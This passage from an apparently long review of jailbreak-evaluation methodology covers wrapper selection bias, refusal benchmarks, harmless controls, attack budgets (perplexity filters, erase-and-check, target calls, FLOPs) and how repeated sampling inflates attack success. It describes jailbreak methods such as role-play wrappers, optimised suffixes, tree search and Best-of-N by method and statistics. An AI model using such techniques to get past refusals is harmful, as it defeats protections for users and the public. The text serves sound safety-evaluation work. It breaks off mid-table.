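where $F(k)$ is the probability that a single wrapper succeeds at most $k$ times. The best wrapper will therefore appear to reach about 18%, although it is no better than the others. With 100 wrappers the figure would be about 22%. With 20 wrappers and 500 requests it would be just under 13%, because larger samples leave less luck to select on.

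Picking the best wrapper inflates its score most when the wrappers' scores are independent. In practice, all the wrappers are applied to the same 50 requests, and some requests are easier to break than others whatever the wrapper. The scores therefore tend to rise and fall together, so the wrappers differ less. If all 20 wrappers broke exactly the same requests, picking the best would cause no inflation. The true inflation in this example is somewhere between zero and 8 points, and a tester can't tell where from the winning score alone.

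The remedy is to pick the wrapper on one set of requests and score it on another. On average, the winner in the example would drop back to 10% on the second set. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the two resulting quantities, which papers often report under the same name. For a fixed collection of wrappers $\mathbf{T}$ and a sample of requests $P_1,\dots,P_n$ from the population $\mathcal{D}$, they are related by

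$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tau\in\mathbf{T}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(L(\tau(P_i));P_i\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{\tau\in\mathbf{T}}\,\mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s\big(L(\tau(P));P\big)=1\big]$$

The left side is the expected score of the best wrapper on the requests used to choose it, and the right side is the success rate of the truly best wrapper on new requests. A tester with a finite selection set may not find that wrapper, so the chosen wrapper's score on new requests can be lower still, but it is an unbiased estimate of that wrapper's success rate.

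This protection is lost if the tester looks at the second set of scores, revises the wrapper and scores it on that set again, because the second set has then become part of the selection. Choosing a wrapper on one model and using it on another is also risky, because the strongest template often differed between the models that Chang and colleagues trained. A low score may then mean only that the wrapper was a poor match for the new model.

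### Must the model be supposed to refuse every request?

The harmful half of the test should contain only requests that a model should refuse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) defines refusal benchmarks as sets of harmful questions for which refusing is the only safe response. If a set includes questions that a model may properly answer, the judge will count good answers as successful attacks.

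Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in the 160 questions that Chu and colleagues used to compare 17 attacks on nine models. Chu and colleagues had merged the usage policies of five companies into 16 categories and written ten questions for each, and two annotators had checked that every question violated its category. Yet the models answered many of the questions without any wrapper. The bare ASR ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 to 0.52 for Vicuna, and it exceeded 0.8 in some categories. Many of the questions are plainly innocuous, such as one in the adult content category about how subscriptions to adult websites work, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe.

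The auditors compared each of the ten questions on political activities with the policy that OpenAI probably had in force at the time of the study. An answer to one question would clearly have violated the policy, answers to seven would have been borderline, and answers to two would not have violated it. Several questions begin with "Can you", so a model could truthfully say it can help without doing anything the policy forbids. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Chu and colleagues had reported that this category had the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban, a claim the auditors call misleading.

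This part of the audit covers one category and one company's policy, so "one in ten" may not hold for the other 150 questions. But Chu and colleagues' figures for each category suggest that the problem is concentrated in six of the 16 categories. The bare ASR, averaged over the models, was between 0.78 and 0.94 in those six and between 0.03 and 0.34 in the other ten. Dropping the six would lower the overall mean from about 0.41 to about 0.15.

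Averaged over all 17 attacks, the success rate was lower than the bare rate in each of those six categories and higher in each of the other ten. Many attacks could revise a prompt up to 50 times, while the bare question got one try, so the increases don't cleanly measure lost refusal. Pooling the categories mixes cases where models give up refusals with cases where they refuse wrapped versions of questions they normally answer. Chu and colleagues suggest that developers may treat the six categories as less harmful and favor usefulness over strictness there. If so, the bare answers reflect that choice rather than a failure of the gate.

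Instead of checking each request against a policy, an evaluator can keep only those that models refuse without a wrapper. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) included a prompt only if, among other conditions, the latest models from major providers refused it. This filter, like a similar one used by Wei and colleagues, removes most innocuous questions and leaves few failures that the wrapper did not cause.

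But the filter also discards the model's most basic failures, the requests it should refuse and doesn't. Given how much responses to the same prompt varied in Larsen's tests, the model will not refuse some of the requests that pass the filter when the tester sends them again. And a filter based on one model's refusals gives that model a better bare score than other models. It is therefore better to choose requests by a written policy, record the bare result for each, and send the bare prompts again in the main test if any were filtered.

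Filtering on the wrapped result is worse. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the jailbroken one. That makes sense for training because it selects the behaviour to correct, but testing the same model on examples chosen this way would give an ASR near 100% because of the selection alone.

### Controls

The basic control is the bare prompt. *AlcaTRAz*, for example, applies 22 attacks and an unattacked condition to the same 1,120 base requests. The bare prompts should get the same sampling settings and number of attempts as the wrapped ones, because repeated sampling alone can get a model to comply with a bare request. Using the same requests in every condition also allows paired statistics.

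A second comparison puts the same harmful requests in a harmless wrapper of similar length and format. If a model refuses less often inside a long role-play, the length may be responsible. The random suffix used by Arditi and colleagues and the reversed rules used by Wei and colleagues were controls of this kind. For a role-play, a tester might use an equally long story with the same layout that gives the model no reason to comply. If refusal falls just as far there, the model refuses less often on long or unusual prompts in general, and the adversarial wording explains little of the drop.

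Neither comparison can show whether the gate still tells harmful requests from harmless ones inside the wrapper. For that the tester needs harmless requests in the same adversarial wrappers. Imagine two gates with these refusal rates:

| Request | Surroundings | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Bare | 96% | 96% |
| Harmful | Harmless wrapper | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful | Adversarial wrapper | 94% | 94% |
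| Harmless | Bare | 3% | 3% |
| Harmless | Adversarial wrapper | 7% | 91% |

Inside the adversarial wrapper, gate A refuses harmful requests 87 percentage points more often than harmless ones, while the difference for gate B is only 3 points because it mostly reacts to the wrapper. On harmful requests alone, the two gates look the same and both seem very robust.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a harm detector trained on plain harmful requests fired on every harmful prompt in a jailbreak template, but also on 78% of harmless prompts in the same template. After the researchers added wrapped harmless prompts to its training, it fired on no wrapped harmless prompts and still caught all the harmful ones. The ASR was therefore the same for both versions, and only the wrapped harmless prompts showed the difference between them.

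The results also depend on which harmless requests the tester picks. *AlcaTRAz* uses 1,120 Quora questions unrelated to any attack. These are suitable for checking that a defence leaves ordinary use alone, but they are easy to get right. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defences for diffusion language models. With two of these defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, the model refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding tasks. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the same two defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model's 12%.

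Those prompts came from *XSTest* (2023), a widely used set for measuring over-refusal, but its harmless prompts are plain questions without wrappers. Part of another dataset, WildJailbreak, contains harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks and comes closer to the last row of the table. Irpan and colleagues used both. The training method that cut jailbreaks most on Gemini 2.5 Flash resulted in an average ASR of 5.7%, and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless prompts. A milder method left the ASR at 38.1% but kept the answer rate at 88.3%. There were only 191 harmless prompts, and the uncertainty range for the 75.5% figure was about 67% to 84%. A harmless control group needs to be large enough to detect over-refusal.

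### The public request sets and their present standing

Four public sets supply many of the requests in this literature.

| Set | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510, of which 110 include an image | None |
| JailbreakBench | 100 in ten categories | 100, each matched to a harmful request by topic |
| StrongREJECT | 313, at least 50 per category | None |
| XSTest | 200, as contrasts to the harmless prompts | 250 in ten types |

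Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's requests using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide. Of its 400 text requests, 200 are standard requests that stand alone, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 100 come with a passage of context. The standard requests suit a wrapper test best because a request that already comes with a long passage is harder to wrap in a controlled way. *SomaliBench Eval* used only the standard requests, on the grounds that copyright is an intellectual property issue rather than a safety issue. Larsen found that responses to copyright requests varied far more than responses to other requests, which is another reason to analyse copyright requests separately.

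HarmBench and StrongREJECT choose requests by nearly opposite criteria. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues wanted many requests where a model could do more harm than a search engine, and added the context passages partly for that purpose. StrongREJECT requires that someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes responses easy to check and safe to publish. A model may reasonably respond differently to the two kinds of request, so results on one set don't necessarily hold for the other.

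JailbreakBench is the most convenient of the four for the control with harmless requests, because it pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic that can go into the same wrapper. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about whether to refuse them. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets, adds that JailbreakBench does not report how well raters agreed on individual prompts.

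XSTest pairs harmless prompts, such as one about killing a Python process, with slightly edited harmful versions, such as one about killing a person. The harmful versions are meant to catch a model that complies with everything, which would otherwise get a perfect score, and not to serve as a full safety test. *aiXamine* (2025), an evaluation suite that includes all 450 XSTest prompts, lists eight types of contrast for the ten types of harmless prompt.

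All four sets are still in use. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) runs HarmBench and StrongREJECT with WildJailbreak, and *AlcaTRAz* and *Beyond the Prompt*, from the same year, use JailbreakBench and XSTest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a review of 56 benchmarks, covers HarmBench and two newer sets: SORRY-Bench, which tests refusal, and OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal on a large scale. Using the older sets makes results easier to compare across papers, but they have been public since 2023 or 2024, so any current developer could have trained on them. A tester who wants to claim that the requests were held out needs to include at least some unpublished ones.

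## Setting the attack budget

Researchers were attacking image classifiers, programs that label pictures, years before chat models existed. The attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and alters its pixels until the label comes out wrong. The usual budget is a cap on how far any pixel may move. If $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one, the attacker must satisfy

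$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where the left side is the largest change to any single pixel value. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention a cap of $8/255$, which is 8 steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Changes that small are hard to see, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat and any other label is a mistake.

The cap covers only small changes to the picture. A classifier that withstands all of them may still fail when an attacker rotates the picture or covers part of it, so Rando and colleagues treat robustness inside the cap as necessary but not sufficient. But two laboratories that use the same pictures and the same $\epsilon$ can compare their results because they are working on the same problem. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, credit this shared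 cap with significant progress in computer vision, although they think it also held back work on other threat models.

### Why text has no agreed bound

*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes adversarial examples in general as small changes to an input that keep its meaning but drastically change a model's prediction. This definition fits a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, where the attacker may swap words for synonyms without changing the right answer.

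Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit on how far an attacker may change the input. A classifier's right answer depends on its input, so an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog and gets the label "dog" has not caused an error. A chat model, as Rando and colleagues point out, should never produce certain content, whatever the input. A harmful response is therefore a failure however much the attacker changes the original prompt.

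Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, note that a malicious user has no reason to make changes to a prompt imperceptible. Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a request, and wrapping it in a 500-word story can leave its meaning intact.

Some attacks are trivial if nothing limits the attacker. Rando and colleagues describe a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model's output is harmful, but the user already had it. A wrapper test avoids part of this problem because the wrapper must not change what the base request asks for. The tester still has to limit the attacker's budget and what else the prompt contains.

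### Limits on the wrapper itself

The strictest limit is a fixed list of wrappers. Anyone with the list can repeat the attack exactly, but the result covers only those wrappers and goes out of date. Boreiko and colleagues expect developers to patch ready-made templates in newer models, which would make an old list a weak test of a new model.

A maximum length also allows wrappers that nobody has written yet. Attacks that optimise a suffix often use 20 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, such suffixes. Yet few role-plays fit into 20 tokens. A length limit also needs a named tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because two models' tokenizers may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

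The limit closest to the definition of a wrapper is that the wrapped request must keep the meaning of the base request. A tester can check this at the input, by having a person or a classifier compare the two requests, or at the output, by relying on the judge, which already compares the response with the base request. But checking only the output can make a model look more robust than it is. If a rewrite has become harmless and the model answers it, the tester records a failed attack, even though the rewrite no longer made the base request. The simplest safeguard is to require the wrapped request to include the base request word for word, which rules out encodings, translations and persuasive rewording.

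### A fluency limit from token pairs

Machine-optimised suffixes often look like gibberish, and a deployed system could reject text that no person would write. Testers can account for this by including a fluency limit in the attack budget. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model has for each token. Text to which the model assigns a low probability has a high perplexity. If testers compute perplexity with the target model, the limit differs between targets. Boreiko and colleagues compute it from a fixed table of counts, so that the same limit applies to all targets.

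They begin with about a trillion tokens of ordinary text, including web pages, books, code and forum posts, and count how often each token follows each other token. An N-gram is a run of $N$ tokens, and here $N=2$. The estimated probability that token $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)+1}{C(w_{n-1})+V}$$

where $C$ is a count and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Adding 1 to the count of every pair keeps pairs that never occur in the data from getting a probability of zero.

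Next they slide a window of 8 tokens along the prompt. Each window contains 7 pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7}$$

The threshold is 38,276, chosen so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text score below it. A prompt is within the budget if all of its windows score below the threshold. In a separate collection of instructions written for chat models, 99.9% of prompts were within the budget.

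This limit is lenient. The counts use the Llama 2 tokenizer, which has 32,000 tokens, so picking tokens uniformly at random would correspond to a perplexity of 32,000. Suppose that six pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh, which never occurs in the data, has a probability of one in a billion. The perplexity is then $10^{27/7}$, about 7,200, and the window passes. If two of the seven pairs never occur in the data, the perplexity is $10^{33/7}$, about 52,000, and the window fails. Boreiko and colleagues also tried longer runs of tokens, with $N$ up to 6, but these separated ordinary text from suffixes less well because most longer runs never occur in the data even when the text is normal.

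The rest of their threat model limits how the attacker reaches the target. The attacker sends one message and gets one response. The system prompt includes an instruction to be safe, and the attacker can't remove this prompt, change the chat format or write the beginning of the response. They let the attacker access the weights so that the results come closer to a worst case.

The filter stopped almost all optimised suffixes that weren't designed to pass it, but redesigned versions lost only 4 to 7 points of ASR, averaged over ten models. A tester who adopts a fluency limit therefore has to let the attack search within it. Filtering old attacks afterwards would mostly measure how many happened to break a limit they weren't designed for.

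A fluency limit can also exclude a whole class of wrappers by accident. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 HarmBench requests and found that the filter rejected 0.3% in English, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Korean or Chinese. In a test of translated requests, this budget would forbid most of the Finnish ones and allow all the Korean ones, regardless of how strange the text would look to someone who reads the language.

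### A guarantee up to a stated length

A test under any of these limits tries only some of the permitted wrappers, but Kumar and colleagues can make a claim about all additions of up to $d$ tokens. Their procedure, *erase-and-check*, uses a safety filter, a separate program that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to $d$ tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure labels the whole prompt harmful.

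Suppose that the filter flags the base request $P$, and the attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. Once the procedure has removed as many tokens as the suffix contains, what remains is $P$, which the filter flags. It makes no difference which tokens the attacker chose. Write $F$ for the filter and $E$ for erase-and-check, each giving 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". Then over a population $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests,

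$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[E(P+\alpha)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[F(P)\big]\qquad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ with }|\alpha|\le d$$

The right side involves no attack, so measuring it takes only bare prompts. A filter that Kumar and colleagues built from Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 requests, and a small classifier they trained for the purpose flagged all 120 of its test requests. On these sets, the procedure is certain to detect at least the same shares under every permitted suffix.

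The guarantee requires extra runs of the filter, and how many depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table's middle column gives the number of erased versions for a 50-token prompt when $d=20$. The last column gives the largest $d$ that Kumar and colleagues tested with each filter.

| Position of the added tokens | Erased versions to check | Largest $d$ tested (Llama 2 / small classifier) |
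|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 30 / 30 |
| In one block anywhere | 810 | 12 / 30 |
| Scattered anywhere | About $10^{14}$ | 3 / 6 |

When the adversarial tokens could be scattered through the prompt, even the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt at $d=6$, compared with a third of a second at $d=2$. Checking more versions of each prompt also creates more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. The Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of harmless prompts when checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but its accuracy fell faster when the added block could go anywhere in the prompt.

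The certificate covers only text added to an intact request. It does not cover paraphrases or translations of any length, and at $d=20$ it does not cover a 400-token role-play. It also applies only to the filter, not to the refusal gate of the model behind it. A developer could use the model's own refusals as the filter, refusing a prompt whenever the model refuses any erased version of it. But the guarantee would then apply to this new system, and would not show that the gate alone resists the same suffixes.

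### Counting target calls

Attack budgets most often limit the number of calls to the target, but papers differ in how many calls they allow and which ones they count. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common rule. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up responses all count, and a batch of ten responses counts as ten calls. The attacker may use earlier responses to write the next prompt, but the target sees only the current prompt. Testing on each request ends at the first success or after $B$ calls.

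Let $y_{i,b}$ be the response to call $b$ for base request $P_i$, and let $c_i(B)$ be the number of calls spent on that request, which is $B$ if no call succeeds. The two measures are

$$\mathrm{ASR@}B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le b\le B}J(y_{i,b};P_i),\qquad \mathrm{ATC}_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(B)$$

ATC stands for average target calls. Take four requests and a budget of 10 calls. If the attack succeeds on call 1 for the first request, on call 3 for the second, on call 10 for the third and never for the fourth, then ASR@10 is 75% and the average is $(1+3+10+10)/4=6$ calls. The last two requests contribute equally to the average, although one broke and the other held. The average therefore needs ASR@B beside it. It also follows directly from the curve of ASR against budget, since

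$$\mathrm{ATC}_B=\sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\big(1-\mathrm{ASR@}b\big),\qquad \mathrm{ASR@}0=0$$

A paper that prints the whole curve has already given the average.

A fixed list of $K$ wrappers is a special case. He and colleagues send each wrapper once at temperature 0. After $K$ calls there is nothing left to try, so they report ASR@K and leave out the average.

They re-ran 11 attacks under this rule, with up to 100 calls per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests, they compared TAP, in which a helper model builds and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, with Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the prompt until one works. TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% with 5 calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% with 100. Two papers that stopped at different budgets could therefore rank the methods in opposite orders without either having made a mistake.

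The lead at 100 calls is only 9 requests out of 200, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps at a single budget. A second set of results makes the reversal more convincing. These are average success rates over five target models on JailbreakBench, in per cent:

| Target calls per request | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
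| Random variations | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 78.6 |

Part of any such increase comes from having more attempts. The curves also kept their overall shapes within the confidence intervals for two of the target models, but those intervals covered only variation from the choice of requests, not from rerunning the attacks or using a different judge.

Attacks that make the same number of target calls can still require different amounts of work. On Llama-3.1-8B, with JailbreakBench requests, one automated attack passed 60% ASR with a single target call per request, but it used an average of 17.5 calls to its helper model. Another needed 13 target calls but only 7.1 helper calls. The choice of helper also affects ASR. When He and colleagues replaced one 7-billion-parameter helper with another of the same size, the average ASR of one attack on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. A budget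 that allows a helper model should therefore specify the model and list its number of calls separately.

### Counting computation

Calls are a poor unit for an attack that does most of its work between them. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where a system's *work factor* is the effort needed to break it. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens costs about $2NL$ operations. For one step of three kinds of attack, the costs are then roughly

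$$\begin{aligned}c_{\text{template}}&=2N_M L_{\text{gen}}+2N_J L_J\\ c_{\text{rewriting}}&=c_{\text{template}}+2N_A L_A\\ c_{\text{gradient}}&=c_{\text{template}}+131\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}}\end{aligned}$$

The subscripts $M$, $J$ and $A$ stand for the target, the judge and the helper model. $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the response and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the prompt during optimisation. The factor 131 covers the 128 candidate suffixes that the gradient attack scores at every step, plus an allowance of 3 for computing the gradient. Only one response per step goes to the judge, so counting responses would leave out nearly all of this computation.

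Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests broken within $\lambda$ steps and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average number of operations spent per request by then. The *risk-compute curve* plots $R$ against $\bar C$ as $\lambda$ grows, up to 10 steps in these experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise it with two numbers, the compute to 50% risk and the average efficiency:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda):R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\},\qquad \mathrm{AE}=\frac{1}{\bar C_{\max}}\int R\,d\bar C$$

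If an attack never reaches 50%, the first number is infinite. On one model, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached 50%, but their average efficiency differed by a factor of seven. The formula for this second number, average efficiency, gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the paper reports risk per trillion operations (TFLOPs), which requires a further division by computation.

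ASR doesn't measure how much compute an attack needs. Against a model with no safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, so their ASR at that point was 100%. But reaching 50% took 9.2 TFLOPs with templates, 11.2 with rewriting and 59.3 with gradients.

The compute totals include the judge, which distorts some comparisons. Against a target with half a billion parameters, templates reached 50% risk after 8.2 TFLOPs. The judge had 16 times as many parameters as the target and processed at least the whole response, so it must have accounted for over 90% of that figure. An attacker who reads the responses in person would not need this compute. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved to a target about 15 times larger, the compute required rose by a factor of only 2.8 for templates, compared with 20 for the gradient attack. They conclude that size protects a model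 much less against attacks that use little compute than against those that use a lot. ASR after ten steps supports this conclusion, since it fell from 99% to 94% for templates and from 99% to 73% for gradients. However, the factor of 2.8 is low largely because the judge stayed the same size.

### Access, verdicts and expert time

Some of an attacker's advantages don't appear in either count. Gradient attacks need the weights of the target, or of another model if suffixes found on it also work on the target. In the second case, the attacker can do all the searching on the other model and send the target only the finished prompt, which uses one target call.

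The attacker's access to the judge's verdicts also matters. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, the helper model in the rewriting attack receives the judge's verdict, success or failure, after every step. If the same judge scores the test, the search may find prompts that exploit the judge's errors. Stopping at the first success, as He and colleagues do, also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success immediately and without extra effort. This is reasonable for an insulting poem but doubtful for technical instructions. According to Rando and colleagues, without expertise even people find it hard to judge whether such instructions are useful.

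Expert time is harder to record. A template that took someone a week to write takes one target call to use, and Boreiko and colleagues count no computation for producing it. They acknowledge this omission, and He and colleagues list the effort of writing templates by hand among the things their protocol does not measure. A tester can at least log the hours, although an hour of an experienced attacker's time is not equivalent to a beginner's.

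### Calls or computation

Computation should not be the main unit, He and colleagues argue, because nobody outside a company knows how many operations its closed model uses for a response. They also argue that a single total combines resources that an attacker can't trade for one another. Ten thousand operations on the attacker's own machine attract no attention, while repeated harmful requests to a company's service may lead to a warning or a suspended account. Ehghaghi and colleagues object to counting calls because one step of an attack can take many times as much computation as a step of another attack. Counting operations puts the work of computing gradients, running helper models and generating responses on one scale, whatever the hardware.

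Both objections are right, but they mostly apply to different situations. When a company keeps the weights private, it can limit calls to the model, and calls are what an outsider can count. When the weights are public, nobody limits calls, and the attacker's main constraint is computing power, which a tester can estimate because the model's size is known. Target calls are therefore the better main unit for closed models, while computation is informative for open ones. It is best reported separately for the target, helper and judge so that readers can exclude any of them. A fixed list of wrappers involves no search, so the choice of unit hardly affects the result.

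It is less clear whether a model deserves credit when attacking it takes a lot of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues think it does, since an attack that takes more resources than it is worth will deter a realistic attacker. Boreiko and colleagues are wary of giving this credit. They compared their token-pair filter with one based on the target's own perplexity, using 50 requests on Llama-2-7B. The adapted attack succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but the median attack took about 4.5 times as much computation with the second. A compute budget between those two medians would have made the second filter look much safer. Their caution seems right for a test of learned refusal. The computation an attack requires affects the risk from a deployed system, but both filters were tested with the same model, so what it had learned to refuse was also the same.

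### A sample budget statement

A reproducible budget also has to describe the target's settings. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that tokenizers, chat templates and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) vary between evaluations, and that papers often don't state them clearly. The budget statement below is for an invented test of an open model with handwritten wrappers. The numbers are examples, but another team would need every line to reproduce the test.

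| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target | Named release and checkpoint, 16-bit weights, the developer's tokenizer and chat template, no system prompt |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, random seeds 1 to 12, at most 1,024 tokens per response |
| Requests | 200 harmful and 200 harmless, none of which the wrapper writers have seen |
| Wrappers | 12 fixed English texts, three each for role-play, claimed authority, output format and added context |
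| Content | The base request appears once, word for word. The wrapper adds at most 400 tokens by the target's tokenizer and contains no part of an answer. |
| Conversation | One user message, with no follow-up and no prefilled response |
| Target calls | For each request, one call in each wrapper ($B=12$) and 12 calls with the bare prompt; 9,600 calls in total, with no early stopping |
| Counting rule | Every generated response counts, including refusals and empty or truncated responses. If an error occurs before generation starts, the tester resends the prompt and doesn't count the failed attempt. |
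| Helper model | None |
| Access | The writers have no access to weights or activations, and see no responses or verdicts from the 400 test requests. |
| Preparation | Two writers with 20 hours each produce 60 candidate wrappers, 15 per class. The testers send each candidate once with each of 100 other harmful requests (6,000 target calls) and keep the best three in each class. |
| Computation | A log of input and output tokens for the target and the judge |

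Stopping after a request's first success would save calls, but later wrappers would then be tested only on requests for which every earlier wrapper had failed. Sending every request with every wrapper gives a single-attempt ASR for each wrapper and ASR@12 for the whole list, and the 12 bare calls give a matching ASR@12 without a wrapper. Another team can later use the token log to estimate the computation, with or without the judge. If the wrappers included machine-generated strings, the statement would also need a fluency limit, with its threshold and the source of its counts.

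For a closed model, the tester can't give a checkpoint or the precision of the weights, and Rando and colleagues warn that companies update such models without announcing it. For OpenAI's models, He and colleagues used dated versions, but they had to take whatever version of the Claude and Gemini models was on offer at the time. The statement for a closed model should therefore give the dates of the test and say whether a refusal by the company's separate content filter counts as a refusal by the model. Sending bare and wrapped prompts in random order over the same days also helps, because a silent update then affects both conditions about equally.

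## How repeated attempts change the measured result

A model that refuses a prompt once may comply on the next call, so ASR@B rises with $B$ even if the attacker only repeats the same prompt. How fast it rises depends on how the chance of success varies between requests.

Start with a single base request. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $B$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^B$, and

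$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in }B\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^B$$

If every request has the same $p$, this is also the expected ASR@B. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of $p=1\%$, where the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts. After 392 attempts it is 98%, although each attempt still has a 1% chance of succeeding.

### One attempt against 392

The number 392 comes from a published comparison. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings for sampling the response. They reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for this attack and 31% for an optimised suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues determined what each figure measures.

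For the suffix attack, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of optimisation on each request and then generated one response. For their own attack, they generated 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge assessed only that one. So the suffix attack's 31% estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 89% for their own attack roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 does. An attack that succeeded on every request once in a hundred attempts would score 1% on the first measure and more than 89% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the suffix attack also gets 392 attempts, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

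They also tested whether the sampling settings matter by themselves. Using the same 100 requests, they drew 49 responses from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 under each of 49 settings. Single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

An invented example with ten requests shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, the attack always succeeds on two requests and never on the other eight, so the ASR is 20% however many attempts the attacker makes. At a higher temperature, it succeeds 60% of the time on the first two and 10% of the time on the others. The average chance of success per attempt is still 20%, but with 49 attempts the attack succeeds at least once on nearly all ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar shift in the real responses. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests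 but raised it slightly for others where it had been almost zero.

### Why the bare prompt needs the same number of attempts

Retrying can also overcome refusal when a request has no wrapper. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks using a set of 160 questions. Chouldechova and colleagues sent those questions to Llama 2 7B without wrappers and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions. The strongest of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

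Extra attempts don't explain the whole rise from the original study's 31%. The re-run also used a different judge and a very high temperature, at which a model often picks unlikely tokens and may write nonsense. Some of the responses counted as successes are acceptable answers to innocuous questions. The result is still a problem for the original comparison, because most of the attacks did worse than asking again.

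In a cleaner test, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 AdvBench requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With one response per request, all three of their automated judges recorded an attack success rate of 0%. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% according to keyword matching, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a model that scored responses against a written rubric. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

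The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent. A judge also has 100 chances to err, so false successes accumulate along with real ones. Nguyen and colleagues do not establish how many of the extra successes are real, but the rubric result and the manual check suggest that many are.

The same attack can have a measured success rate of 0% with one attempt per request and about 50% with 100 attempts per request. If each attempt independently had a 0.7% chance of getting past the model's refusal, about half of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A tester who tried each of the 50 requests only once would still have about a 70% chance of seeing no successes.

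Suppose a wrapper has no effect, and each attempt at a request has a 2% chance of getting past the model's refusal with or without it. A tester who allows 50 wrapped attempts and one bare attempt per request will find that 64% of requests succeed at least once with the wrapper and 2% succeed without it. The tester may then attribute the 62-point difference to the wrapper. With 50 bare attempts, the difference would be zero.

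Equal budgets prevent this mistake, but the difference between the two conditions still depends on the size of the budget. In the next example the wrapper does work, raising every request's chance of breaking from 2% to 20%:

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
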